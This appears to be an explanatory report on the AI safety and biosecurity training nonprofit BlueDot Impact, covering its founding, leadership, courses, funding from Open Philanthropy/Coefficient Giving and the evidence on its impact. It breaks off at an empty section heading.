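# BlueDot Impact: its founding, co-founders, leadership and funding

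## How did BlueDot Impact begin, and who founded it?

Dewi Erwan, Jamie Bernardi and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact in Cambridge, England, in August 2022. The nonprofit trains people to work on AI safety and biosecurity, helps them into jobs and gives some of them grants. It has a team of 20 and has trained more than 10,000 people, according to its *About us* page.

BlueDot Impact grew out of courses that began within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. EA Cambridge, a local group in the movement, ran the courses before BlueDot existed. BlueDot does field-building in AI safety and biosecurity. Field-building means enlarging or strengthening a field by recruiting, training, connecting and funding people rather than by doing its research. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced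 AI, including misuse and loss of human control. Biosecurity is the equivalent work on pandemics, natural or deliberate.

### From a discussion group to a course

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Erwan, of EA Cambridge, thought this was a poor introduction to the field. It was unclear whether newcomers needed to know any machine learning. Beginners had nowhere else in the city to go, so they joined the same discussions as experts, and everyone had large, random gaps in their knowledge. Keen newcomers stopped coming, presumably because they felt lost, and the experts got little from the discussions either. Erwan compared the situation to that of a physicist who tells people how exciting quantum physics is when no university offers a degree in it.

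In November 2020 he discussed this with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who published the essay series *AGI safety from first principles* that year. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks.) Ngo offered to put together a curriculum. They first tried it on people who could go on to teach it. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world signed up, and from January to March 2021 Ngo and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, each took five of them through seven weeks of reading and discussion.

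This was a cohort-based course, in which small groups do the same reading each week and discuss it with a facilitator. Erwan borrowed the model from the "EA Fellowship", a seminar programme within effective altruism. His main arguments for it were that people finish the reading if others expect them to, and that someone interested in a neglected problem often has no one nearby to discuss it with.

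Ngo revised the curriculum heavily after the pilot and again after the summer. In the version he published in late 2021, the early weeks explained what AGI might be, why it might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and how that could end in catastrophe. There, Ngo distinguished between outer and inner alignment, as much of the field does. Outer alignment concerns the difficulty of writing down a reward (the score a system is trained to maximise) that captures what people want from a complex task. Inner alignment is the problem that a system may learn to pursue something else even when the reward is right. In the later weeks, participants read about remedies: training systems on human feedback, breaking up tasks that are too hard for people to check into parts they can check, and interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a neural network. The last week of reading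 was on governance.

### The summer of 2021

Applications for the second round opened in late May 2021. Erwan expected about 50, but about five times as many came in. He thought lockdowns might partly explain the high number. His write-up gives the total as 268 in one place and 258 in another, without explaining the difference. EA Cambridge accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators, five of whom led two groups each.

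The organisers ranked participants by career level and knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, so that people in each group of about five would have similar backgrounds. Ngo gave an introductory talk in mid-July, and the groups then met online for an hour and a half each week for seven weeks, with about two hours of reading before each meeting. Governance groups had different readings for the last three weeks. Participants could then spend roughly ten hours over four more weeks on a project of their own.

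About 120 people, or 71%, attended at least three quarters of the discussions, though that figure may be unreliable. Erwan later admitted that during the next round, in 2022, the organisers had little idea who came to each session because most facilitators ignored the attendance form. There is no sign that the 2021 records were better.

After the course ended, 83 participants filled in a feedback form. On average, they put their chances of pursuing an AI safety career at 57.5% before the course and 68% after it. Erwan reported this as a 10% increase, though it is a rise of about ten percentage points.

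People gave both numbers on the same form at the end of the course. Erwan chose this because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their commitment when they are trying to get a place. But people who have just enjoyed a course may remember being less sure beforehand than they were. Half of the people accepted never replied, and those who lost interest were probably less likely to reply. There was also no comparison group, so the survey cannot show how many would have become more interested in an AI safety career over the summer anyway. It does show that the typical respondent already thought such a career more likely than not before the course, so the course was mostly reaching people who were leaning that way.

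The other answers were consistent with this. On the risks of future AI, 49% of respondents had not changed their minds, 42% were more concerned and 5% were less concerned. Respondents gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend the course. The 15 facilitators who gave feedback estimated that one or two people in each group were at least 80% likely to go into the field. One participant had been considering the field for five years and concluded that it was not for them, which is arguably also a useful result. Most respondents were in their mid-twenties, and 82% were men.

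Erwan published a long list of mistakes. One was running the round without a proper team, which he thought caused many of the others. The application form asked vague, open questions. Some people wrote pages and others a sentence, and he suspected he had turned down good candidates for being terse. The scheduling tool worked very badly for anyone outside British Summer Time, and applicants in India saw one hour of each day instead of 24. Participants did not get full details of the project until about week six, and a talk on how research has an effect took place when the projects were nearly over. There were only two social events, although many people said the connections they made were a large part of the value. Some groups dwindled to nothing, and Erwan felt he should have stepped in sooner to move the remaining members.

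A few participants found the readings too philosophical and too far from the machine learning of the day. One said that some of the governance material was more intuitions and open questions than knowledge. Another came away thinking the AI safety community was too insular and needed people from other disciplines. The written exercises got the lowest rating, 5.7 out of 10, largely because facilitators never brought them up. Many participants wanted more time or help with their projects, and people were still confused at the end about several central ideas, including inner and outer alignment.

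Someone who had taken the pilot made a more pointed criticism. After Ngo published his revised outline, this person noticed that the compulsory readings on goals now assumed that an AGI would have large-scale goals. The commenter had learned from the earlier version of the course that this was not logically necessary. Ngo agreed, and swapped in an excerpt from Joe Carlsmith's *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021). Another reader later wished that the material contained more counter-arguments to the standard case for AI risk. Erwan had raised a version of this point when he wondered whether there should be a separate programme to weigh the arguments for and against.

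### The round of 2022, and the "first course"

Erwan and Bernardi ran the next round in early 2022, still at EA Cambridge. Of the 450 people who applied to the alignment track, which covered technical AI safety, 342 received offers. The organisers had also advertised a governance track.

The early 2022 round is probably the course that BlueDot now counts as its first. BlueDot's timeline lists only "reading groups" for 2021, then the launch of "our first AI safety course with 400 participants" in 2022. The figure of 400 fits the early 2022 round well if it covers both tracks. But that round was the third, and it began about seven months before BlueDot was founded. "Reading groups" is also a poor description of 2021, when EA Cambridge had an admissions process, facilitator training and a set curriculum. Erwan has elsewhere called the 2022 course the second iteration, apparently leaving out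 the pilot.

The first alignment course under the BlueDot Impact name seems to have been the one that ran from February to April 2023. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes the team as the same as before, "now under a new project called BlueDot Impact".

### Three founders

The notes to Hear This Idea's 2022 podcast episode, *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations*, describe Erwan as the previous executive director of EA Cambridge, the local group, and as biosecurity adviser to the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative. After the summer of 2021, he wrote that the AI course had prompted plans for similar courses on alternative proteins, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear security.

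Bernardi had the technical background, which he described in *Jamie Bernardi* (Bernardi, 2023), an article for the magazine of St John's College, Cambridge. He graduated in physics in 2019 and spent two years as a machine-learning engineer at Audio Analytic, a Cambridge start-up whose software recognised sounds such as breaking glass and barking dogs. During the pandemic he also worked part-time with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on a "pessimistic" learning algorithm, which assumes the worst case and requests human help when it predicts that its next action might do harm. He applied for a grant to continue this work full-time, left his job and planned to do a PhD afterwards.

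Bernardi then met Erwan, who needed someone to run the AI safety course. Bernardi had taken four years to reach the forefront of the field and could see the use of a faster route. He says he started working on the courses in 2021. Erwan said he organised the summer round without a team, so Bernardi probably joined after it, in time to prepare for 2022. He planned to continue his research alongside the courses, but demand for them grew and they became his main work.

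Saunter's route is harder to trace, and almost all the evidence concerns food. Like Bernardi, Saunter studied at St John's, arriving in 2017. Protein Report's *Cellular Agriculture Cambridge University*, a directory entry for a student society dating from 2019, lists Saunter as one of its three founders. Cellular agriculture means growing animal products from cells. It is a branch of alternative proteins, the effort to replace conventional meat with plant-based, fermented or cultivated products.

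By early 2022 Saunter had written a course on alternative proteins. EIT Food Alt Protein Project's *Welcome to the Fundamentals Program by the Alt Protein Project*, the page for a later adaptation, credits Saunter with the original curriculum. As advertised in Future of Protein Production's *Cambridge University Alt Protein Society*, the programme ran for eight weeks from the end of January, with two to three hours of reading and a 90-minute facilitated discussion each week. It had a technical track and a track for policy and entrepreneurship. The Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternative proteins, helped to develop it. In April 2022, four months before BlueDot's founding, Saunter was still speaking for the Cambridge Alt Proteins Society, on a Cambridge Festival panel advertised by CRASSH (2022), a humanities research centre at the university.

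A later account gives Saunter a larger role. The notes to another podcast episode, Tech Can't Save Us' *Courses on AI Safety and Biosecurity with Will Saunter* (2024), say that Saunter, by then BlueDot's biosecurity lead, "turned a university reading group into a learning offering". But the notes are publicity for an interview, and they are hard to reconcile with Erwan's 2021 account, which traced the AI course to his conversation with Ngo and did not mention Saunter. Saunter probably built the protein course while Erwan, and then Bernardi, ran the AI course, and the three of them then combined the two.

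### A separate organisation

In its announcement in late 2022, BlueDot Impact described itself as "a non-profit project" founded by the team mainly responsible for the AGI safety and alternative protein courses. It said the team had separated from the local EA group to focus solely on the courses. Local EA groups have many other activities, and Erwan's list of mistakes from 2021 suggests that Erwan was taking on too many of them. The founders said that they had since worked with teaching experts on the discussion sessions, formalized their course design process and begun to build a permanent team. Bernardi put more weight on demand. He also mentioned a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation, probably Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has said it supported BlueDot in June 2022.

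BlueDot became a company on 27 June 2023, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)*, its entry in the UK's official register. This was ten months after the date BlueDot gives for its founding. It is a private company limited by guarantee without share capital, which means it has no shareholders and its members promise to contribute a fixed sum if it is wound up. Many British nonprofits use this form, though it does not by itself make an organisation a charity.

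EA Cambridge had its own company, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC. (A CIC, or community interest company, is a type of British company set up to benefit the public.) Companies House's *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* shows that it was formed on 30 September 2021 and was renamed Meridian Impact in May 2024. It is still active, so BlueDot is a new body and not the old one renamed. The register does not make clear which of the two, if either, held BlueDot's money and employed its staff before June 2023.

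### The name

The first commenter on the announcement asked why the new organisation had chosen the name BlueDot when another biosecurity project already used it. The question mattered because the organisation was itself planning a course on biological risks. The commenter did not identify the other project, but it was probably the Toronto company BlueDot, whose software maps the spread of infectious diseases.

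Erwan replied that he did not expect significant problems. He had been thinking about names since the summer of 2021, and the team and the people they surveyed overwhelmingly preferred this one. The team had taken advice from inside and outside biosecurity, always used the full name "BlueDot Impact", and for the time being publicized the names of the individual courses more than its own. He also wrote that "we" had discussed the clash with the other BlueDot in August and September.

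A commenter asked whether that last sentence meant that the other BlueDot had been happy about the name, or that it had objected and the founders went ahead anyway. No answer from Erwan appears in the thread. Another commenter, who knew both organisations through biosecurity work, was "a little annoyed". The confusion has not entirely gone away. BlueDot Impact still states in capitals on its website that it is not the Canadian company, and now adds that it is not a note-taking app.

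## Who has led BlueDot since 2022, and how has it changed?

Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, is the only one of its three founders who certainly still works there. Jamie Bernardi left for AI policy research, probably in early 2024. Will Saunter is probably the unnamed "Co-Founder" on the current team page. BlueDot has moved from Cambridge to London and then to San Francisco, roughly quadrupled its staff in a year, and started finding jobs and money for the people it teaches.

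### Erwan as chief executive

It is not clear when Erwan became chief executive. The notes to his interview with Hear This Idea in November 2022, three months after the founding, describe him as "a co-founder". The hosts of a 2025 London event, Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact*, introduced him the same way. BlueDot Impact's *Head of Operations*, a job advert from around the end of 2025, lists the role as reporting to "Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's CEO".

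Erwan was not necessarily promoted in 2025 and may have been in charge from the start. A person can be both co-founder and chief executive, and Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that helps people set up AI safety organisations, had an obvious reason to prefer the title of co-founder. The documents show only that he was chief executive by about the beginning of 2026.

He also mentors fellows at MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. In MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, he offers to help fellows found an AI safety or security company, or start an ambitious field-building project. He suggests, for example, persuading a particular group, such as maths olympiad winners or elite military units, to commit to AI safety. Fellows would spend a week or two choosing a project and the rest of the programme carrying it out.

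### Bernardi's move into policy

In autumn 2023 Bernardi was BlueDot's AI Safety Lead. His main job was to keep the courses and the AI safety strategy up to date, with advice from researchers at OpenAI, RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Cambridge's Machine Learning Group. BlueDot had also begun teaching British policymakers working on AI regulation.

A few months later Bernardi took a winter fellowship at GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI. There he co-wrote the paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. He then became a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. According to his profile there, he "previously ran" the BlueDot course and planned to work on ways for governments to help society adapt to advanced AI, and on what Britain and the United States could learn from each other. It is unclear exactly when he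 left BlueDot, and the GovAI fellowship may have overlapped with his job there.

Bernardi does not seem to have explained publicly why he left. He may have wanted to work on policy himself, though this is a guess based partly on an article he wrote in autumn 2023. He had expected AI safety to remain a niche field well into the 2020s, until ChatGPT changed his mind. He was excited about the AI Safety Summit that Britain was about to host at Bletchley Park, and he expected a decade of back and forth between industry and governments over how fast AI should go. He had also just been teaching policymakers, and he had never meant to give up research when he took on the courses. But in the same article he called the courses his continuing responsibility and gave no sign that he was leaving.

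His latest known role is independent AI policy researcher, which is how the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, described him in 2025. *Friends for sale*, the work it featured, is about the long-term effects of AI companions, chatbots that people use for company.

### Is Saunter still there?

Saunter was BlueDot's biosecurity lead in September 2024, when he gave the podcast interview mentioned earlier. Happenstance, a website that compiles profiles of professionals, lists three guides by him from that summer on biosecurity projects and careers. The interview is the last item in its list of his work for BlueDot.

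The best evidence that Saunter stayed is the number of job titles on BlueDot Impact's team page. The page listed 20 titles in November 2026, and BlueDot gives its team size as 20, so each title presumably belongs to a different person. The "CEO" and "Co-Founder" listed under "Leadership" would then be different people. Erwan is the CEO and Bernardi has left, so the co-founder would be Saunter.

The co-founder might not be Saunter if Bernardi has returned or if BlueDot has given the title to someone who joined later, though there is no sign of either. Even if it is Saunter, the title doesn't show what Saunter now does.

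### Later staff and the board

Li-Lian Ang was BlueDot's first hire and was its product manager in 2025, according to the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025). Ang was still writing for BlueDot's blog in November 2026, but has probably changed roles, because "product manager" is not among BlueDot's 20 current job titles.

Adam Jones led BlueDot's AI safety talent programmes, including the large AI Safety Fundamentals courses. By March 2026 he had moved to the AI company Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference that uses AI to check its entries against sources. Bernardi had run the same courses, so Jones probably took over from him, though it is unclear when Jones joined and left BlueDot.

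Several other people write for the blog. Chris Strahle has published a guide to leading discussion groups, and Joshua Landes has written about a hackathon and a four-day teaching experiment called Context Week. It is hard to tell who runs what, because the blog doesn't give its writers' job titles and the November 2026 copy of the team page lists only titles. These include heads of courses, operations, talent investing, and grants and special projects, as well as an interim head of campus.

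BlueDot's team page does not list a board. British law requires a company to have at least one director, so somebody is legally responsible for overseeing BlueDot, but the page does not show who that is or whether anyone independent of the staff can overrule or replace the chief executive. This matters more now that BlueDot has raised $71 million.

Bernardi's profile at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes BlueDot as an "education charity". A registered charity in England would have trustees. BlueDot usually calls itself a nonprofit, or more recently a "philanthropic startup", and neither term shows whether it is a registered charity.

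### From Cambridge to San Francisco

BlueDot moved to London in 2023. By autumn 2025 its staff worked at LISA, a shared office for AI safety organisations, alongside Apollo Research and others. BlueDot announced an expansion to San Francisco that year and moved its headquarters there in 2026. Most of its staff are now in London or San Francisco.

Some of BlueDot Impact's pages are out of date. One still lists London as its headquarters and San Francisco as a second office, and its figures for money raised and people trained are also older. The advert for a head of operations already referred to "our San Francisco headquarters", so the leaders had probably decided on the move by the end of 2025.

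BlueDot's staff was very small until recently. In late 2025, about three years after its four founders started it, BlueDot had five people, according to *Startup studio*, its blog post about recruiting founders. The job advert from around the same time gave a team of eight, up from four people four months earlier.

BlueDot could still train thousands of people a year, probably because it hired outsiders to lead the discussions. Jacob Haimes, who hosts *Into AI Safety*, led them as a contractor. The official headcount therefore probably understates how many people BlueDot pays.

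BlueDot Impact's growth in participants is hard to date. Its timeline lists 400 participants in 2022, "Trained 900" in 2023, "Trained 3,500" in 2024 and over 10,000 by 2026. The later numbers are probably running totals. If they were annual, BlueDot would have trained about 4,800 people by the end of 2024. It reported a total of just over 5,000 in November 2025, so it would have trained only a few hundred people in most of 2025, even though it launched monthly courses that year.

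BlueDot set two different staffing targets for 2026. In the job advert, it planned to have more than 25 people within 12 months. On its recruitment page, *Work with us*, the target was 20, which it reached by November 2026. It now plans to reach 50 within another year, which would mean adding 30 people, about twice as many as it added the year before.

### What BlueDot runs now

The online courses are still free and cohort-based. There are four main ones:

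- AGI Strategy, where most people start, covers where AI is heading and what might make it go well.
- Technical AI Safety is for people who want to work on aligning, controlling or constraining AI models.
- Frontier AI Governance covers the role of governments.
- Biosecurity includes defence against biological attacks that AI makes easier.

Each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks, according to BlueDot Impact's home page in November 2026. Beginners can take a 90-minute introduction first. Groups are bigger and discussions longer than in 2021, with about eight people per group and two-hour sessions, according to a slightly older description by BlueDot Impact.

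The list no longer includes alternative proteins, the subject of Saunter's original course. Saunter's later title suggests a move from proteins to biosecurity, but BlueDot does not seem to have said when or why it dropped the protein course.

BlueDot also runs full-time programmes in person. It brings people to San Francisco for the eight-week Deep Field Fellowship and pays for their flights, housing and food. The next round runs from 1 February to 26 March 2027. According to BlueDot Impact's *Programs*, the fellowship is for people who have decided to work full-time on making AI go well but are new to the field or know only one part of it. The same page advertises an AI Security Bootcamp, which teaches practical security skills to technical people.

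Incubator Week lets people try founding an organisation together for five days. It began in autumn 2025, when seven people spent a week in BlueDot's London office. Staff wanted to find at least one pair of co-founders ready to start an organisation. BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1*, written the following week, reports that they were still unsure whether they had succeeded. The participants produced six documents setting out problems and possible solutions, on subjects from data-centre security to crisis simulations. BlueDot later gave £50,000 to one start-up from that group, Exona, which works on pricing the risks of AI models.

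At first BlueDot invited the strongest people from its AGI Strategy course to Incubator Week. The programme has since moved to San Francisco, and participants normally apply with a friend, colleague or existing co-founder. Pairs who pitch successfully can get up to $200,000 in grants within two weeks. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* lists 50 past participants and more than $10 million raised in outside funding. It does not break the funding down by project, so one or two large investments could account for most of it.

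### From teaching to placing and funding people

In its 2022 announcement, BlueDot Impact presented itself only as a provider of courses. Its aim of getting participants into useful careers has changed little, but it now does far more to help them get there. On the page for its *Technical AI Safety* course, it says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Staff look for promising participants during the course, introduce them to people who are hiring, and offer small grants to those ready to start a project.

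This gives the courses a second purpose. BlueDot Impact's *Announcing incubator week v2* calls two of them "our feeders" for the incubator. Participants still come to learn, but staff are also deciding whom to back. That could help a talented newcomer who knows nobody in the field. It could also discourage participants from admitting confusion or arguing against the course's assumptions if they think staff are judging them, though there is no direct evidence that this happens.

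The current job titles also reflect the change:

| Team | Jobs | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership | 2 | CEO; Co-Founder |
| Courses | 7 | Head of Courses; Biosecurity Specialist |
| Programs | 2 | AI Safety Strategy & Curriculum |
| Grants & Special Projects | 5 | Rapid Grants Lead; Career Transition Grants Lead |
| Talent Investing | 2 | Head of Talent Investing; Talent Investor, Biosecurity |
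| Operations | 2 | Head of Operations; People Ops |

In 2023 and 2024, Bernardi's and Saunter's titles named the subjects they covered, AI safety and biosecurity. Many of the new titles describe what BlueDot does for people after, or instead of, a course. The team page doesn't define "talent investing", but it presumably means picking promising people and spending time and money on them.

The new grants, programmes and teams are well documented, and BlueDot seems to have added them without replacing its teaching. Courses remain the largest team, and the total number of people trained roughly doubled between November 2025 and November 2026. Programmes, grants and talent investing together now account for nine of the 20 jobs, compared with seven in courses, but some of the nine are in "special projects", which could cover almost any kind of work.

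## Who funds BlueDot, and what evidence supports the spending?

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is BlueDot's only known funder. Its five known grants total about $32.1 million, or 45% of the $71 million BlueDot says it has raised. It is unclear who gave the rest. Many of BlueDot's alumni work on AI safety, but there is little published evidence on how many would have done so without BlueDot.

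### The known grants

Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their foundation, Good Ventures, publishes the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. All five grants to BlueDot were for general support, so BlueDot could spend the money on any part of its work.

| Date | Amount | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | $2,009,000 | Not stated |
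| June 2023 | £300,000 ($388,890) | Not stated |
| July 2023 | £1,220,321 ($1,542,364) | Not stated |
| August 2024 | £3,867,018 ($4,977,548), later changed to $2,468,511 | Two years |
| 2025 | $25,649,888 | Three years |

The first grant is very likely the seed money that Bernardi mentioned. Good Ventures lists it under Open Philanthropy's work on "growing and empowering the EA community". With it, the founders had about $2 million in funding two months before the date they give for BlueDot's founding.

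Two smaller grants followed a month apart, according to Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* and *BlueDot Impact — General Support (July 2023)*. By 2024 Open Philanthropy was funding BlueDot under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" and no longer mentioned effective altruism.

The 2024 grant shrank after Open Philanthropy announced it. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact general support 2024* gives the original figure of almost $5 million. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* gives about half that and notes that the amount changed in February 2025, but doesn't explain why. Open Philanthropy may have cancelled the second year because it was already planning the much larger 2025 grant, but this is a guess. Good Ventures reports that the 2025 grant was to help BlueDot "build the workforce needed to safely navigate transformative AI",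 whereas the stated aim in 2023 and 2024 was to help people increase the impact of their careers.

### The money with no known source

In late 2025 BlueDot Impact said it had raised $34 million since 2022, though it has also given the figure as $35 million. Open Philanthropy's five grants total $34.6 million, counting the 2024 grant at its original size, so Open Philanthropy probably supplied nearly all the money BlueDot had raised by then.

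BlueDot's timeline fits this explanation. BlueDot says it raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, and each figure matches one Open Philanthropy grant. BlueDot also seems never to have subtracted the 2024 cut, which would make its totals about $2.5 million too high. Alternatively, other donors may have happened to give about the same amount as the cut.

By November 2026 BlueDot had raised a total of $71 million. About $37 million of that came in roughly the last year, more than BlueDot had raised in its whole previous history, and nobody seems to have said publicly where it came from. BlueDot names no donors beside the figure, its 2026 timeline includes the new headquarters but no fundraising, and none of the known grants is from 2026.

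The simplest explanation for the $37 million is another grant from Coefficient Giving, which had already supported BlueDot five times and was reviewing grant applications with it in May 2026. A new donor is also possible. If Coefficient Giving gave the whole amount, it has supplied nearly all of BlueDot's money, but if it gave none, its share has fallen from over 90% to 45% in a year.

BlueDot's accounts may eventually help, though company accounts don't have to name donors. Companies House shows that its first financial year ended on 30 June 2024, with accounts due the following March. If BlueDot has kept the same year-end, its accounts for the year to June 2026 are due around the end of March 2027.

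### What it means to rely on one funder

The 2025 grant averages about $8.5 million a year. BlueDot plans to grow from 20 staff to 50, and it would be hard to replace that much money quickly if Coefficient Giving did not renew. The cut to the 2024 grant shows that even an announced grant can change. But three years of unrestricted money is more security than many nonprofits have, and BlueDot can move money between programmes without asking permission if its plans change.

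BlueDot's independence from its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is harder to judge. BlueDot teaches newcomers which risks from AI matter most and what to do about them, and Coefficient Giving has strong views on both. Staff might hesitate to teach that the funder's priorities are mistaken, even if it never asked to see a curriculum. There is no public evidence that Coefficient Giving has interfered in the courses.

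Published criticism of concentrated funding is mostly about the AI safety field as a whole. *Introducing SyDFAIS* (2025), a proposal for coordinating AI safety field-building that uses BlueDot as its case, lists "concentrated funding sources" among the field's weaknesses. Longview, a philanthropic adviser that runs a fund with more than 2,000 individual donors, argues that some organisations need broad support to show they are independent of major funders and industry. Longview was not writing about BlueDot, and it has an interest in the argument because it is raising money for the fund, but the point applies to BlueDot fairly well. BlueDot does not seem to have replied publicly to either concern.

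### Giving money away

BlueDot also does regranting, which means passing on money raised from donors as grants to other people or projects. It had awarded $12.6 million by November 2026. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* breaks down most of that:

| Type of grant | Size | Total awarded | Number | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid | Up to $20,000 | $4.3 million | 1,359 | $3,200 |
| Career transition | $20,000–$200,000 | $5.3 million | 84 | $63,000 |
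| Media | $20,000–$200,000 | $803,000 | 11 | $73,000 |
| Seed | $20,000–$200,000 | $1.5 million | 19 | $79,000 |

These come to $11.9 million. Grants from Incubator Week may account for the remaining $0.7 million, but BlueDot doesn't say.

Almost all of this is recent. BlueDot launched a $1 million fund alongside its AGI Strategy course in 2025 and had given out $130,000 two months later. It has since awarded about $12 million in roughly a year. Even without staff and course costs, that is well above the yearly average of the 2025 grant, so some of the unexplained $37 million was probably meant for regranting.

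Rapid grants began as a way to pay for computing. The first 77 totalled just over $50,000, an average of about $650, and went mostly to course participants and facilitators doing technical research, according to BlueDot Impact's *We've given out USD50 000 in rapid grants*. BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000 and later to $20,000, and began to fund things like meetups, travel and living costs. Staff sometimes approached people and suggested they apply for funding for work they were already doing. This may be a good way to find strong projects, but these grants are the least likely to affect whether the work happens.

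BlueDot does not publish the names of the people who decide on its grants. Its staff include a head of grants and separate leads for rapid and career transition grants, who presumably make or recommend most decisions. The rapid grant form takes about 15 minutes to complete, and a decision takes about five days. Applicants don't need to have taken a course, but BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* says that course participants, alumni, facilitators and active members of the field are more likely to receive funding.

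BlueDot reviews applications for career transition grants more closely. Staff check that the request fits the programme, then review the applicant's work, sometimes consult an expert or a referee, and interview selected applicants. Recipients must work on the transition full-time and send weekly updates, and they return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. BlueDot can't send grants to 23 countries, including China and India.

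BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* says applicants don't have to show that they couldn't make the move without funding. Staff want to know what the money would change, such as how soon someone could start or how ambitious their plan could be. Coefficient Giving has a similar programme with a stricter test. Its *Career development and transition funding* says it wants to fund people who can't get enough money elsewhere, or can get it only with significant restrictions. Coefficient Giving also pays for degrees, which BlueDot generally does not.

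In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications to its programme jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, and that it would still make the final decisions. This probably saved both organisations work, but it also made the two programmes less independent than they look, because BlueDot's staff could assess a Coefficient Giving application from someone BlueDot had already turned down.

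### How many people, and in what jobs?

BlueDot's figure of more than 10,000 people trained is its own count of people who have taken its cohort-based courses. BlueDot doesn't define "trained" or say how many finished. *Who we are*, an earlier BlueDot report on its work, used a clearer measure, saying that over 2,000 people had "graduated" from its AI safety courses since 2022. Both figures are evidence that many people want the courses, but not of what the courses changed.

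BlueDot also points to its alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Impactpool's *BlueDot Impact*, a BlueDot recruitment text, puts their number in the "hundreds", out of more than 7,000 people trained at the time. BlueDot has long taught technical staff at frontier AI companies, so some of these alumni probably worked there before they enrolled.

BlueDot Impact says on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. It doesn't define an impactful role, or say which graduates it followed or how many replied.

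The 25% figure is hard to believe if it refers to full-time AI safety jobs and to everyone BlueDot has trained. A quarter of 10,000 people is 2,500, but BlueDot estimated in late 2025 that only about 2,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety. The figure probably covers a smaller group of recent graduates, a much wider range of jobs, or both. It might also include people living on BlueDot's own career grants, in which case BlueDot could raise its placement rate by making more grants.

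### The study of the 2022 course

The best evidence is *2022 AI alignment course impact*, BlueDot's follow-up of the alignment course that Erwan and Bernardi ran in early 2022. It compared what people were doing when they applied with what they were doing at the time of the study. The course cost roughly £440 per student.

Of the 342 people offered places, 18 were already working on AI safety at the start. By the time of the study, 123 were doing so more or less full-time. This is much better evidence than the 2021 participant survey because BlueDot looked at people's jobs, not just what they hoped to do. BlueDot also counted everyone who got an offer, so it could not improve the result by leaving out people who dropped out.

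But we can't credit the course with the whole increase of 105, because some of these people would surely have found jobs in AI safety without it. Of the 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, which was growing quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. BlueDot argues from their survey answers that the course helped these 85 find good roles sooner, which seems plausible.

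The other 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career. BlueDot compared their original plans with what they did next, read their survey answers, and concluded that most would not be in the field without the course. If that is right, the course was cheap at about £150,000 in total, or £7,500 for each of the 20, even if it did nothing for anyone else. But this is BlueDot's own judgement, and people who apply for an AI safety course may be more interested in the subject than they admit on the form.

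Bernardi has since doubted that anyone can do better. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him saying in 2024 that "you'll never know the counterfactual", because people take a course when they are already interested in its subject. The post argues that helping someone into the right job sooner and bringing in someone who would never have found the field are both worth funding, but that a placement rate doesn't distinguish between them. It also suggests that junior researchers may no longer be in short supply, with perhaps 2,500 people finishing research fellowships in 2026. If so, some of BlueDot's alumni may be getting jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have taken.

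BlueDot could probably learn something about its courses' effect by tracking the applicants it rejects. It turned down 108 of 450 applicants in 2022 and could have checked how many of them now work on AI safety. The rejected applicants were presumably weaker on average, but comparing those just above and just below the admission cutoff would still be informative. When a course has too many good applicants, BlueDot could also choose among the borderline ones by lottery and follow both groups. Neither BlueDot nor anyone else seems to have published either kind of comparison.

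Even a perfect study of the 2022 course would provide little evidence about most of the current spending. BlueDot had no San Francisco fellowship and no grants of up to $200,000 at the time, and it received nearly all of the $71 million later.

Coefficient Giving hasn't published an evaluation of BlueDot either, as far as is known, but it describes one encouraging case. Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft, decided to change careers after taking a BlueDot course. A grant from Coefficient Giving helped pay for a master's degree, and Souly later joined the UK AI Security Institute, where she tests whether advanced models show signs of misalignment. Coefficient Giving calls the course "AGI Strategy", but BlueDot launched that course only in 2025, after Souly had started at the institute, so she presumably took an earlier one. Coefficient Giving chose this example from among its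 successes, and the effect of the course is hard to separate from that of the grant and the degree.

The funder's continued support is some evidence in BlueDot's favour. The funder's staff have probably seen figures that BlueDot doesn't publish, and they increased their support more than tenfold between the first grant and the fifth. But a grantmaker can reasonably decide that BlueDot is the best available way to bring people into AI safety without knowing how many people joined the field because of BlueDot.

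## What do BlueDot's leaders say about AI risk and about building the field?

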